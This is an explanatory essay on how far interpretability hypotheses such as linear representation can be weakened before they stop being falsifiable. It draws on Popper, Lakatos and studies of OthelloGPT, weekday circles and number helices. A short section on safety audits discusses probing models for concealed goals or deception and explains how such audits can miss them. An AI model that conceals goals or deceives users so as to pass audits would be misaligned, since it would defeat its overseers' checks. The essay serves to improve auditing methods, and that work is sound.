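# How far interpretability hypotheses can be weakened before they stop ruling anything out

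## What it means for an interpretability hypothesis to rule something out

Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's outputs by examining what happens inside it. Their explanations rest on general hypotheses about how networks are organised internally, for example that a network stores each concept in a form that can be read with simple arithmetic. Researchers have found counterexamples to the best known of these hypotheses, and have usually responded by weakening them. A weaker hypothesis is more likely to be true, but it rules out fewer possible observations, and one that rules out none gives no information about the network.

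Interpretability hypotheses matter in practice because AI developers and outside evaluators hope to check models for dangerous properties by looking inside them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) includes monitoring for dangerous cognition among the field's goals. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability can serve as evaluation only when its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that many current claims don't meet this standard.

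### Activations, directions and the tools for reading them

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer uses weights, which are numbers learned during training, to turn one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for a particular input is the activation at that layer, and each number in the list is the value of one neuron. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in *d*-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a fixed proportion in which the neurons' values change together. For example, moving along one direction might raise neuron 5 by two units for every unit it lowers neuron 9, and leave the other neurons unchanged.

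Some directions in a language model's activations appear to carry meaning. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matched the step from "man" to "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues think this result probably did much to make the idea prominent (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). If the steps match, adding the same list of numbers to the activation for any male word should give roughly the activation for its female counterpart. Gender is then a feature, the field's word for a property of the input that a network represents.

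To look for a feature, a researcher can train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, so it succeeds when the property varies along a direction. Probing does not alter the network, but a researcher can also intervene by changing an activation during a run, for instance by setting a neuron to zero (ablation) or adding a direction (steering), and observe how the output changes.

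Superposition is the proposal that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry matches one concept. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that a researcher claims carries out one task.

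### Three claims in their boldest form

The linear representation hypothesis, in its strongest form, is that every feature a network uses is a direction in its activation space. This rules out any feature that the network uses but no direction captures. Lee, Canby and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They trace its popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who wrote, "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space".

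Monosemanticity is the claim that each neuron responds to one concept. It rules out a neuron that fires for two unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Modularity is the claim that a network's computation divides into separable parts with one job each. It rules out a part whose removal damages another part's job. An auditor who knew that both claims held for a network could label its neurons one by one, trace the parts that use them and produce a complete inventory. A single sound counterexample is enough to refute either claim.

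### Empirical content

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1959) compared natural laws to prohibitions. For example, the law of conservation of energy amounts to the statement that there is no perpetual motion machine. He called the possible observations that contradict a theory its potential falsifiers, and defined the theory's empirical content as the class of these falsifiers. Theory *x* has more content than theory *y* if every observation that would refute *y* would also refute *x*, and some observation would refute *x* but not *y*.

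Popper's own illustration uses four statements about closed orbits:

- All orbits of heavenly bodies are circles.
- All orbits of planets are circles.
- All orbits of heavenly bodies are ellipses.
- All orbits of planets are ellipses.

Restricting "heavenly bodies" to "planets" makes the statement less universal, so a comet on a long ellipse is no longer a counterexample. Replacing "circles" with "ellipses" makes it less precise, because circles are only one kind of ellipse. The statement that planets have elliptical orbits is weakened in both ways and rules out the least of the four, but it still rules out a planet with an egg-shaped orbit.

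Popper held that purely existential statements such as "there are white ravens" have no empirical content, because a white raven may exist somewhere no matter how many black ones an observer records. He allowed that an existential claim can become testable when combined with a richer theory. Chemists searched in vain for element 72 (hafnium) until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties, which they could then look for.

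Weakening a theory after a counterexample is ordinary scientific practice, and Popper's definition does not by itself separate a good revision from a bad one. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, proposed judging the whole series of theories that successive revisions produce. The series is progressive if each new version predicts some fact that its predecessor gave no reason to expect, and if some of these predictions turn out correct. Otherwise it is degenerating. Lakatos regarded a revision that resolves the contradiction only by reinterpreting words as "content-decreasing" and unscientific. Kepler gave up the precision of the circle when he adopted ellipses, but he published them with a law that fixes how a planet's speed varies along its path, so astronomers had a new prediction to check.

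The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes Lakatos's example of how revising a mathematical conjecture can go wrong. Euler conjectured that in every solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals two. A picture frame is an exception because it has a hole through it. A mathematician can save the conjecture by restricting it to solids without holes, then restrict it again when the next exception appears. Taken to the limit, these restrictions leave only the statement that the formula holds for all solids for which it holds. Similarly, if an interpretability researcher counts as a feature only what a linear probe can find, then all features are linear, whatever the network is like.

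### From a vague hypothesis to a strong one

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) applied Popper's demand for falsifiable hypotheses to interpretability. They thought researchers relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and they showed what they wanted instead by rewriting one vague hypothesis three times.

The "very weak" version was "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of [deep neural network] function." Nobody can refute it, because nobody has specified what "foundation" excludes. The next version predicted that if selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist. An experiment could contradict that, but the hypothesis includes no estimate of how many such neurons would arise by chance, and they might exist without doing anything. The third version predicted that ablating selective neurons would lower the network's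 accuracy.

The strong version predicts that ablating curve-selective neurons should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. Leavitt and Morcos offer a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on patterns spread over many neurons. If so, zeroing a direction that represents curves should reduce accuracy more than ablating single neurons. Together, the two experiments can therefore provide evidence for one hypothesis and against the other.

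Lee, Liu and colleagues apply this standard to later work and rate the hypotheses behind intervention-based methods as weakly to moderately falsifiable. Intervening on one supposed feature often alters several behaviours. The same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one. Different features can appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

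### Five ways of weakening

Revisions of interpretability hypotheses tend to use one or more of five moves.

1. From "all" to "some": "all features are directions" becomes "some features are directions".
2. Redefining the feature: a linear probe does poorly at telling white discs from black in a network trained on the board game Othello, and very well at telling "mine" from "yours".
3. Admitting a larger mathematical object: language models place the days of the week around a circle, so a feature may now be a shape in two dimensions instead of a single direction.
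4. Admitting a more powerful reading method: where a weighted sum fails to recover a property, the researcher trains a probe that is itself a neural network.
5. Loosening the threshold for success: a claim that used to require 99% accuracy from the probe now requires 80%.

Some ways of weakening a hypothesis remove more of its content than others. Going from "all" to "some" can remove all of it, since it turns a prohibition into an existential statement. Lee, Canby and colleagues point out that a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that this feature was never one of the "some". They propose naming the model, layer, feature and data in every claim. Narrowing a claim from all features to a named group gives up universality but leaves a claim that can still fail, as in Popper's step from heavenly bodies to planets.

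Popper accepted changes of definition only if scientists treat the result as a new system and test it afresh. The new definition for the Othello network therefore needs to pass a test of some further prediction, because the high accuracy that prompted the definition cannot also serve as its test.

Allowing larger objects or stronger reading methods lets more arrangements count as success, just as allowing ellipses as well as circles lets more paths count as orbits. For reading methods, this reaches a limit when a probe is powerful enough to work out the answer from the raw input. Such a probe can also work out the answer from any activation that preserves the input, so its success is evidence about the probe rather than the model.

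The effect of a threshold is easiest to see in the definition that Lee, Canby and colleagues propose. Fix a model, a layer, a feature and a distribution of inputs. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights *W* and some constant *b* satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}(x)+b,\;y(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here emb(*x*) is the activation for input *x*, *y*(*x*) is the true value of the feature, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, 𝔼 is the average over inputs and ε is the tolerated error. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the left-hand side is the probe's error rate. If *W* is zero, the probe ignores the network and always gives the same answer. For a property present in half of all inputs, its error rate is then 0.5, so a tolerance of 0.5 rules nothing out. For a property present in 1% of inputs, always answering "no" is wrong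 only 1% of the time, so requiring 99% accuracy also rules nothing out. Dangerous behaviour may well be similarly rare, so a high accuracy figure is a poor guide unless the rate of the behaviour is reported with it.

### Two questions for every case

It is hard to measure directly how much a weakened hypothesis still rules out, but one useful check is whether a null model, a system known to lack the claimed structure, would pass the same test. Leavitt and Morcos describe how researchers were too slow to ask this about saliency maps, which are heat maps meant to mark the parts of an image on which a network bases its decision. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of a network's weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps as before. The maps also often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no trained network.

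*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this check into a statistical test. The researcher runs the interpretability method on the real network and scores how well its explanation fits, then does the same for *B* randomised networks. If *k* of these score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1). For example, if none of 99 randomised networks scores that high, the p-value is 0.01.

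Passing a test gives a hypothesis only limited support. Lee, Canby and colleagues observe that rejecting a null hypothesis, such as that activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, does not establish that the network's representations are linear. A network with fully random weights is also a lenient comparison, because it lacks everything that training produces, not just the structure in dispute.

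The other question is whether the claim predicts the result of an intervention that played no part in forming it. A probe can show that a property is recoverable from the activations, but not that later layers use it. Lee, Canby and colleagues treat these as separate claims that need separate evidence. The intervention must be new because a researcher who selects a direction for its effect on the output cannot count that effect again as evidence for the claim.

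Lee, Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two readings that fit the same data. In a translation model's training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, and one neuron determines whether the Spanish output takes the masculine form. The neuron may detect doctors, which would mean the model assigns gender by profession, or it may detect males, which would mean the model works as it should. No training example separates the two readings, but a sentence about a female doctor would, as would an intervention whose result the researcher had predicted from one reading and not the other.

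### Why an all-clear needs a stronger hypothesis

A safety audit examines an AI model for dangerous properties, such as a concealed goal or a tendency to deceive users. It can end in a finding that the property is present or an all-clear that it is absent. By Popper's logic, one observed instance verifies a finding, which is an existential statement. An instance can also refute an all-clear, which is a statement of non-existence, but no search can verify one, because the search may have missed something.

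Suppose an auditor finds a direction that tracks deception in a particular model, and removing it changes the model's behaviour as predicted. This finding requires linearity to hold only for that feature in that model, and the experiment provides evidence that it does. To conclude that a model lacks a dangerous property, the auditor must also assume that the method would have revealed the property in any form it could take, including forms nobody has thought of.

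Each of the five weakenings undermines this premise. If only some features are directions, deception may not be one of them. If success depends on matching the network's definition of the feature, the auditor may have looked for the wrong feature. A search for straight lines can miss a property that lies along a curve, and a simple probe can miss one that only a powerful probe can read. If the threshold is loose, the network may still contain the property in the few inputs where the probe errs.

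Popper argued that we cannot establish that something does not exist, because nobody can search the whole world. But a network is finite, and an auditor may have all of its weights, so the auditor can verify some negative claims about it. For example, an auditor can check that no linear probe at layer 20 separates honest from deceptive answers in a given test set with more than 60% accuracy. To conclude from this that the model does not deceive, the auditor needs a further hypothesis about all the other layers, inputs and forms of representation.

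## The Othello board: linearity restored by redefining the feature

Othello is a two-player game played on an 8×8 board. A player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of past moves does not directly show who holds which square.

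In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 20 million such lists. Each list was a game of random legal moves, with each move given only as the name of a square. The network, OthelloGPT, received no rules and no picture of a board. It has eight layers, and its activation at each layer is a list of 512 numbers. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a version trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still erred only 0.02% of the time on those games.

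Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer. On a network with random weights they were wrong 27% to 29% of the time, so training seemed to have added little that a linear probe could extract. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time at layer 7, compared with about 26% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

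They also showed that the network uses this representation. They adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one disc changed, and the network's predictions shifted to the moves that were legal on the altered board. OthelloGPT therefore appeared to use a feature that no direction captured, which the strong linear representation hypothesis rules out.

### "Mine" and "yours"

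Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained network and changed the question. Their probes reported whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Black moves on odd-numbered turns, so "mine" means black on odd turns and white on even ones. They measured accuracy at eight successive points in the network:

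| Probe | Feature | First point | Fifth point | Best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

The linear probes for colour failed because the same direction represents black on one turn and white on the next. To detect black, a linear probe would need a positive weight on the "mine" direction on odd turns and a negative weight on even turns, but its weights are fixed. A nonlinear probe can recover colour by combining ownership with the turn. The new labels also suit the task. Othello's rules treat the two colours alike, so a network that records discs relative to the player about to move can use the same weights to find legal moves for both players.

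This redefines the feature, and Nanda and colleagues were aware of the danger. They write that "what constitutes a natural feature may be in the eye of the beholder", and imagine a model of physics with a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, and another a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity.

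### Flipping a disc by adding a vector

The new definition implied a further prediction that could test it independently of the probe accuracy that had prompted it. If each square has a "mine" direction, then adding that direction to the activations should make the network treat the square as belonging to the player about to move, and the moves it predicts as legal should change to match. The nonlinear account gave no reason to expect this. Under the linear account, the same vector should work in every game, whereas Li and colleagues had computed a new adjustment for each position.

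Nanda and colleagues tried this on 1,000 partly played games, adding the vector at every layer. If the altered board had *N* legal moves, they took the network's top *N* predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Without any edit, the average was 2.723 errors. Adding the vector reduced it to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the step-by-step method. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which Li and colleagues had not tried, and the average fell from 2.73 errors to 0.02.

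The network's attention heads, which carry information from earlier moves to the current one, gave further support. Some heads attend only to the current player's past moves, and others only to the opponent's. This pattern fits a code of "mine" and "yours", and it does not depend on a probe. The revision was progressive by Lakatos's standard, because it predicted new facts and the predictions came true.

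The linear board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, correct move predictions sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this became more common towards the end of the game. Edits to the board still worked at this stage, so the researchers suggested that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves.

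### Later tests of the Othello result

The original baseline, a random network, was too easy to beat. Nanda and colleagues report about 35% accuracy for linear probes on random weights, but a probe that always answers "empty" is right about half the time. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used a stricter baseline, a predictor that is given which player placed each disc and when, but never flips any. On "mine, yours, empty", the predictor scored 81% and the linear probe 99%, which closed 92% of the gap between the predictor and perfect accuracy. On black and white, the predictor scored 80% and the linear probe only 74%. Only the new labels therefore allow a linear probe to provide evidence that the network tracks flips.

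A linear probe can read the board from a layer even when the network is not using that board to choose its moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions of the network and edited one layer at a time. A one-layer network chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read much of the board from it, but editing that board did not change its moves as expected. In the eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers. Probes were 99.5% accurate in the last two layers, but edits there had no effect, probably because the network had already used the board by then.

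*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the network keeps a second copy of the board state. The researchers removed the directions found by a linear probe after layer 5, then trained a new linear probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, and they took this to confirm that the representation is unique. But because the second probe was also linear, the result doesn't rule out a nonlinear copy.

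One recent result makes the linear claim more precise instead of weaker. Linear probes for the board's 64 squares, each with three possible states, use 192 directions, and the linear hypothesis allows these to be unrelated. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built all 192 from one vector per square, one vector per state and a shared rule for combining them. Their probe kept 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the linear probe's parameters, while a generic compression of the linear probe to the same size reached only 85%. Edits based on these vectors left almost no errors, although the researchers chose each edit's strength separately for each test case, which makes success easier. They do not claim that the network builds the board this way.

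The result also holds in some other models. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used linear probes to read and edit a chess model's representation of the board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on several versions of Othello at once and found that directions learned from the classic game could edit boards in another version almost as well as that version's own directions.

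Changing the rules or the training games exposes its limits. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, kept the network's design fixed and simplified the rules, for example by removing flips. Probes could still read the board in every version, but each simplification made edits less effective. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe Vafa and colleagues' finding that a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games can predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. The evidence for a linear board that guides play is strongest for the deeper networks trained on random games under standard rules.

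### How many labellings a linear probe rules out

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 measures how much a linear claim forbids. Take *N* activations in *d* dimensions and label each one "yes" or "no". There are 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible labellings. A linear probe without a constant term can produce only those in which a flat boundary through the origin separates the two groups. If the points are in general position, meaning that no *d* of them lie on one such boundary, the number of labellings it can produce is

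$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

For ten points in three dimensions, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) = 92 of the 1,024 possible labellings, so the claim that a property is linear rules out 91% of them. If *N* is no larger than *d*, the formula gives all 2<sup>*N*</sup> labellings, and the claim rules out nothing. At *N* = 2*d*, the claim rules out exactly half.

OthelloGPT's activations have 512 dimensions. A linear probe could fit any labelling of 512 board positions in general position, so a perfect fit would not be evidence of anything. With 2,000 positions, it could fit fewer than one labelling in 10<sup>100</sup>, by Cover's formula. Nanda and colleagues trained their probes on far more positions and tested them on 1,000 separate games, so the probes' flexibility cannot explain their 99% accuracy. But Cover's formula treats all labellings as equally likely, and real properties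 often follow from something simple in the input, so a baseline like Garg's is still necessary.

The formula also shows why linear probes failed for "black" and "white". Suppose a network stores ownership of a board square along one axis and whether the turn is odd or even along another. The four combinations form the corners of a square. The probe's constant term counts as an extra dimension, so *N* = 4 and *d* = 3, and a linear probe can produce 14 of the 16 labellings. It cannot produce the two that group diagonally opposite corners together. "Black" is one of these, because it covers "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even turns.

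### The dispute over powerful probes

A more powerful probe can produce more labellings, so its success rules out less. Language researchers had argued about this before the Othello work. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, linear and nonlinear probes had similar accuracy, but the linear ones were much more selective.

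The random network plays a similar role in the Othello case. Its activations preserve some information about the moves, so a probe that could compute flips itself should have done well on them, but Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe did barely better than a linear one. The nonlinear probe's high accuracy on the trained network is therefore good evidence that the network, not the probe, computed the board state.

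Pimentel and colleagues (2020) disagreed with the preference for simple probes. If the aim is to measure how much information an activation contains about a property, they argued, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, since a weaker one only underestimates the amount. Write *X* for the input, *H* for the activation computed from it and *T* for the property. The information *I* that each contains about *T* then satisfies

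$$I(T;H)\le I(T;X)$$

If the input can be recovered from the activation, the two sides are equal, and an unlimited probe with enough data would find whatever the input contained. In Othello, the moves determine the board, so this probe could read the board perfectly even from an untrained network, as long as the network's activations preserve the moves. Causal tests face a related problem when researchers place no limits on the alignment map. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) warn in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that lax limits can admit too many claims about representation.

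Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how hard a property is to extract. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels, which it transmits in batches. After each batch, both train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. The total number of bits sent is the description length. With three possible answers, a label takes 1.58 bits before the probe has learned anything, and about 0.015 bits once the probe gives the right answer a probability of 99%. If a property is easy to read, its labels soon take few bits each, while random labels take many bits for longer, even if a powerful probe eventually memorises them. Researchers can compare description lengths across networks, including random ones, instead of arguing over which probes to allow.

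### What would refute the claim, and what a free choice of feature costs

"The board is linearly represented" is too vague to refute, because it is false if squares are labelled black or white and true if they are labelled "mine" or "yours". A testable version, with the details that Lee, Canby and colleagues ask for, would be that after layer 5 of the OthelloGPT trained on random games, "mine", "yours" and "empty" are directions for every square, and later layers use them to choose moves. The claim about directions would fail if linear probes scored no better than Garg's 81% on new games. The claim about later layers would fail if adding the directions changed the model's predictions of legal moves no more accurately than adding random vectors of the same length.

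An auditor who may redefine the feature after seeing the results can easily find a linear one by chance. In Cover's example with ten points in three dimensions, a random labelling has a 9% chance of being linear. If the auditor tries 20 unrelated definitions, the chance that at least one is linear rises to 85%. The auditor should therefore report how many definitions they tried, try the same number on a null model, and test the chosen definition with new data and a new intervention.

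An auditor may wrongly give a model the all-clear because they never tried the right definition of a feature. Someone who had searched OthelloGPT with linear probes for black and white would have found accuracy only a few points above a random network's, and could have concluded that the model did not track the board. The Othello researchers could calculate the true board for every position and check any new definition against it. An auditor looking for a concealed goal usually has no true answers to check against, and may not know which definitions to try.

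## Days, numbers and sequence positions: from single directions to curved shapes

For the days of the week, researchers kept the feature and changed the geometry, whereas in the Othello case they had kept the single direction and changed the feature. They replaced the direction with a flat subspace (a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions), and later with a curve inside that subspace. How much this weakens the claim depends on how precisely they specify the new object. Claiming that the days lie on some curve rules out almost nothing, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, but claiming that they lie on one particular curve rules out more than claiming that they lie in the plane containing it.

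### A circle of weekdays

Latitude and longitude are two features with a direction each, even though together they fill a plane. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that can't be split like this. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or into parts that never occur together, as with breeds of dog, and irreducible otherwise. A circle is irreducible because, however the axes are turned, a point's position on one axis limits where it can be on the other.

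Real data seldom meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored how closely features met them. They grouped the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, an early language model, into 1,000 clusters and ranked these by how irreducible they appeared. The cluster for days of the week ranked 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. In all three, the activations lay around a circle in calendar order. The researchers could interpret few other clusters, and could not tell whether they had failed to recognise some features or whether such features are rare.

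To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Mistral 7B answered 31. GPT-2 got 8, one more than it would have scored by always giving the same day, so a model can contain the circle without being able to calculate with it.

The researchers then edited the circle in the two better models. They took the five dimensions in which the activations varied most, trained a linear probe to map them onto a circle, and moved the activation to the point for a different day. They also set everything outside the circle's plane to its average, so that no other copy of the day could affect the answer. In early layers, this edit moved the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the layer's whole activation did. When they tried points inside and outside the circle,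 where activations do not normally fall, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle.

Someone who thinks features are single directions could still call the circle's two axes two features. Engels and colleagues' definition of irreducibility excludes this, but they acknowledge that the definition is purely statistical and does not depend on how later layers use the axes.

### Seven points in six dimensions

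Any two points lie on a line, any three lie in a plane, and any seven lie in some flat six-dimensional subspace. That Mistral 7B's seven average activations for the days occupy only six of 4,096 dimensions is therefore uninformative, because the same is true of any seven points in any network, including a random one.

The claim first rules something out at five dimensions, and it rules out more with each dimension removed. Seven random points in a space of thousands of dimensions are all about equally far apart, so the best-fitting plane captures only about a third of their variance. A claim that a plane captures 90% of the variance would exclude almost every random arrangement.

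The hypothesis rules out more if it also requires calendar order. Seven days can go round a circle in 360 different orders, counting clockwise and anticlockwise as the same, so a random arrangement has a 1 in 360 chance of matching the calendar. For twelve months the chance is about 1 in 20 million. Engels and colleagues considered up to four planes for each cluster, which raises the chance for the days of the week to at most about 1 in 90.

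These odds apply only if the researcher finds the plane without using the day labels. Given seven points in general position in six dimensions, a linear probe can place them on a circle in any order. The probe for the weekday edits worked in five dimensions, just below this limit. On the seven averages, it had 10 adjustable weights to match 14 coordinates, so a good fit would be weak evidence. The month probe had the same 10 weights to match 24 coordinates, so it was a much harder test. The stronger evidence for the weekday circle is that it also appeared in clusters formed without labels, and that editing it changed the answers.

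### Linearity as addition and scaling

The weekday circles led Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, to restate the linear representation hypothesis in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah had helped write the 2022 paper that popularised it, and now judged that its definition had run together two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The restatement keeps only the second claim, which has two parts. Features combine by addition, and a feature that is present more strongly has the same vector, only longer. In symbols, the activation is

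$$h = b + \sum_i r_i\,v_i(z_i)$$

where *b* is a constant, *z<sub>i</sub>* is the value of feature *i* (such as Tuesday), *v<sub>i</sub>*(*z<sub>i</sub>*) is the vector for that value and *r<sub>i</sub>* is its intensity. The original hypothesis is the special case in which each feature has only one vector.

If features combine by addition, context cannot change a feature's vectors. For example, if the day and the language of a text are separate features, the step from Monday to Tuesday must point in the same direction in French as in English. If it doesn't, a defender could call "Monday in French" a feature of its own. The claim therefore rules something out only if researchers list the features beforehand and limit how many dimensions each one can have. Without that limit, one feature could fill the whole space and be the only term in the sum, and any activations would fit the claim.

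Under the scaling requirement, changing only a vector's length must not change what it represents, so half of Tuesday's vector must still mean Tuesday, only more weakly. Mistral's circle fits this requirement because the model's answers followed the angle. Olah and Jermyn thought that a failure of either part would send researchers "back to the drawing board", but that most existing methods could accommodate multidimensional features. The Othello results still hold under the restatement, because reading a feature with a weighted sum and changing it by adding a vector both test this mathematical kind of linearity.

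Olah and Jermyn considered also requiring that a weighted sum approximately recover each feature's intensity, but were unsure whether this belonged in the definition. The requirement would rule out considerably more. Suppose at most *k* of *m* possible features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that recovering them all with weighted sums takes a number of dimensions that grows roughly with *k*<sup>2</sup>. Nonlinear methods need only roughly *k*, ignoring logarithmic factors in both cases.

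### A helix for numbers

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) specified their curve much more tightly. They proposed that three language models represent each number *a* from 0 to 99 as a weighted combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle that repeats every *T* steps, so the circle with *T* = 10 gives the last digit. Together with the linear term, the circles form a generalised helix. Nine vectors fix the position of every number, whereas a hundred arbitrary points would need 99 dimensions.

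To test the helix, they gave the model GPT-J an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number with the helix's point for the right one. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the right answer:

| Replacement | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| The real activation for the right number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The real activation's strongest directions of variation, equal in number to the helix's terms | 6.13 |
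| Polynomial with as many terms as the helix | 3.09 |

A flexible enough curve might succeed regardless of how the model represents numbers, so Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a helix to the numbers in random order. This shuffled helix had no causal effect. The correctly ordered helix also did well on subtraction, but it did worse than the strongest directions of variation on dividing by five, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation. They therefore claim only that the model uses the helix for addition, and allow that other tasks may use additional structure. They also traced which layers build the helix for the sum, but could not isolate how those layers combine the two inputs.

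### Counting characters, and why curves arise

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a linear probe can succeed on a feature that does not lie along a line. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. A linear probe predicted the number of characters so far in the line, explaining 98.5% of the variance. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions. The probe succeeds because the curve advances steadily in one direction while it winds through the others.

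The model also uses these six dimensions. Deleting them had a large effect on its predictions only where a line break came next. Replacing their contents with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension would not be enough. With 150 counts along a line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest would need enormous activations. The model also has to compare the count with the line width, which attention heads do by multiplying vectors. If each quantity were a single number, the product would simply grow as either one grew. If they are angles *c* and *w* on a circle, the product is

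$$\cos c\cos w+\sin c\sin w=\cos(c-w)$$

which is largest when the two match. Some of the model's attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the match comes just before the line is full.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) generalize the argument in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. If years lie on a straight line, a weighted sum can recover only the year itself, rescaled and shifted. If the line bends into further dimensions, a weighted sum can also pick out a period such as the 1980s. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) searched Llama 2-7b for every function of the year that a weighted sum could recover from the titles of songs, films and books, and found some that roughly separate the decades. Adding vectors from the resulting curve shifted the release dates the model gave. The experiment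 compared this only with the unmodified model, so vectors from a straight line might have worked as well.

Modell and colleagues also propose a rule for all such shapes, that a feature's values and its directions in activation space match one to one and continuously. When the feature is the year, this rules out gaps, crossings and loops. In GPT-2, the order of the years along the curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order. When the feature is the day of the week, with only seven separate values, the rule rules out only two days sharing a direction, because continuity doesn't constrain isolated points. It rules out more if the times between the days also count as values. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral places "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday on the circle.

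### Predicting the shape before looking

Work from 2026 derives the shape of a model's representations from the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observed that how often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that word embeddings, which are vectors learned from such counts, must then place the months in a circle, and large language models matched the prediction. The geometry persisted even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and derives the musicians' "circle of fifths" from chord statistics. By Lakatos's standard this is progress, because researchers can now predict a shape in advance and be proved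 wrong, whereas if they look at activations first they can always find some shape to describe.

The same result means that the presence of a circle alone is weaker evidence that a language model calculates with it, because embeddings learned from word counts also contain a circle and do no calendar arithmetic. These embeddings are therefore a better null model for that claim than a random network.

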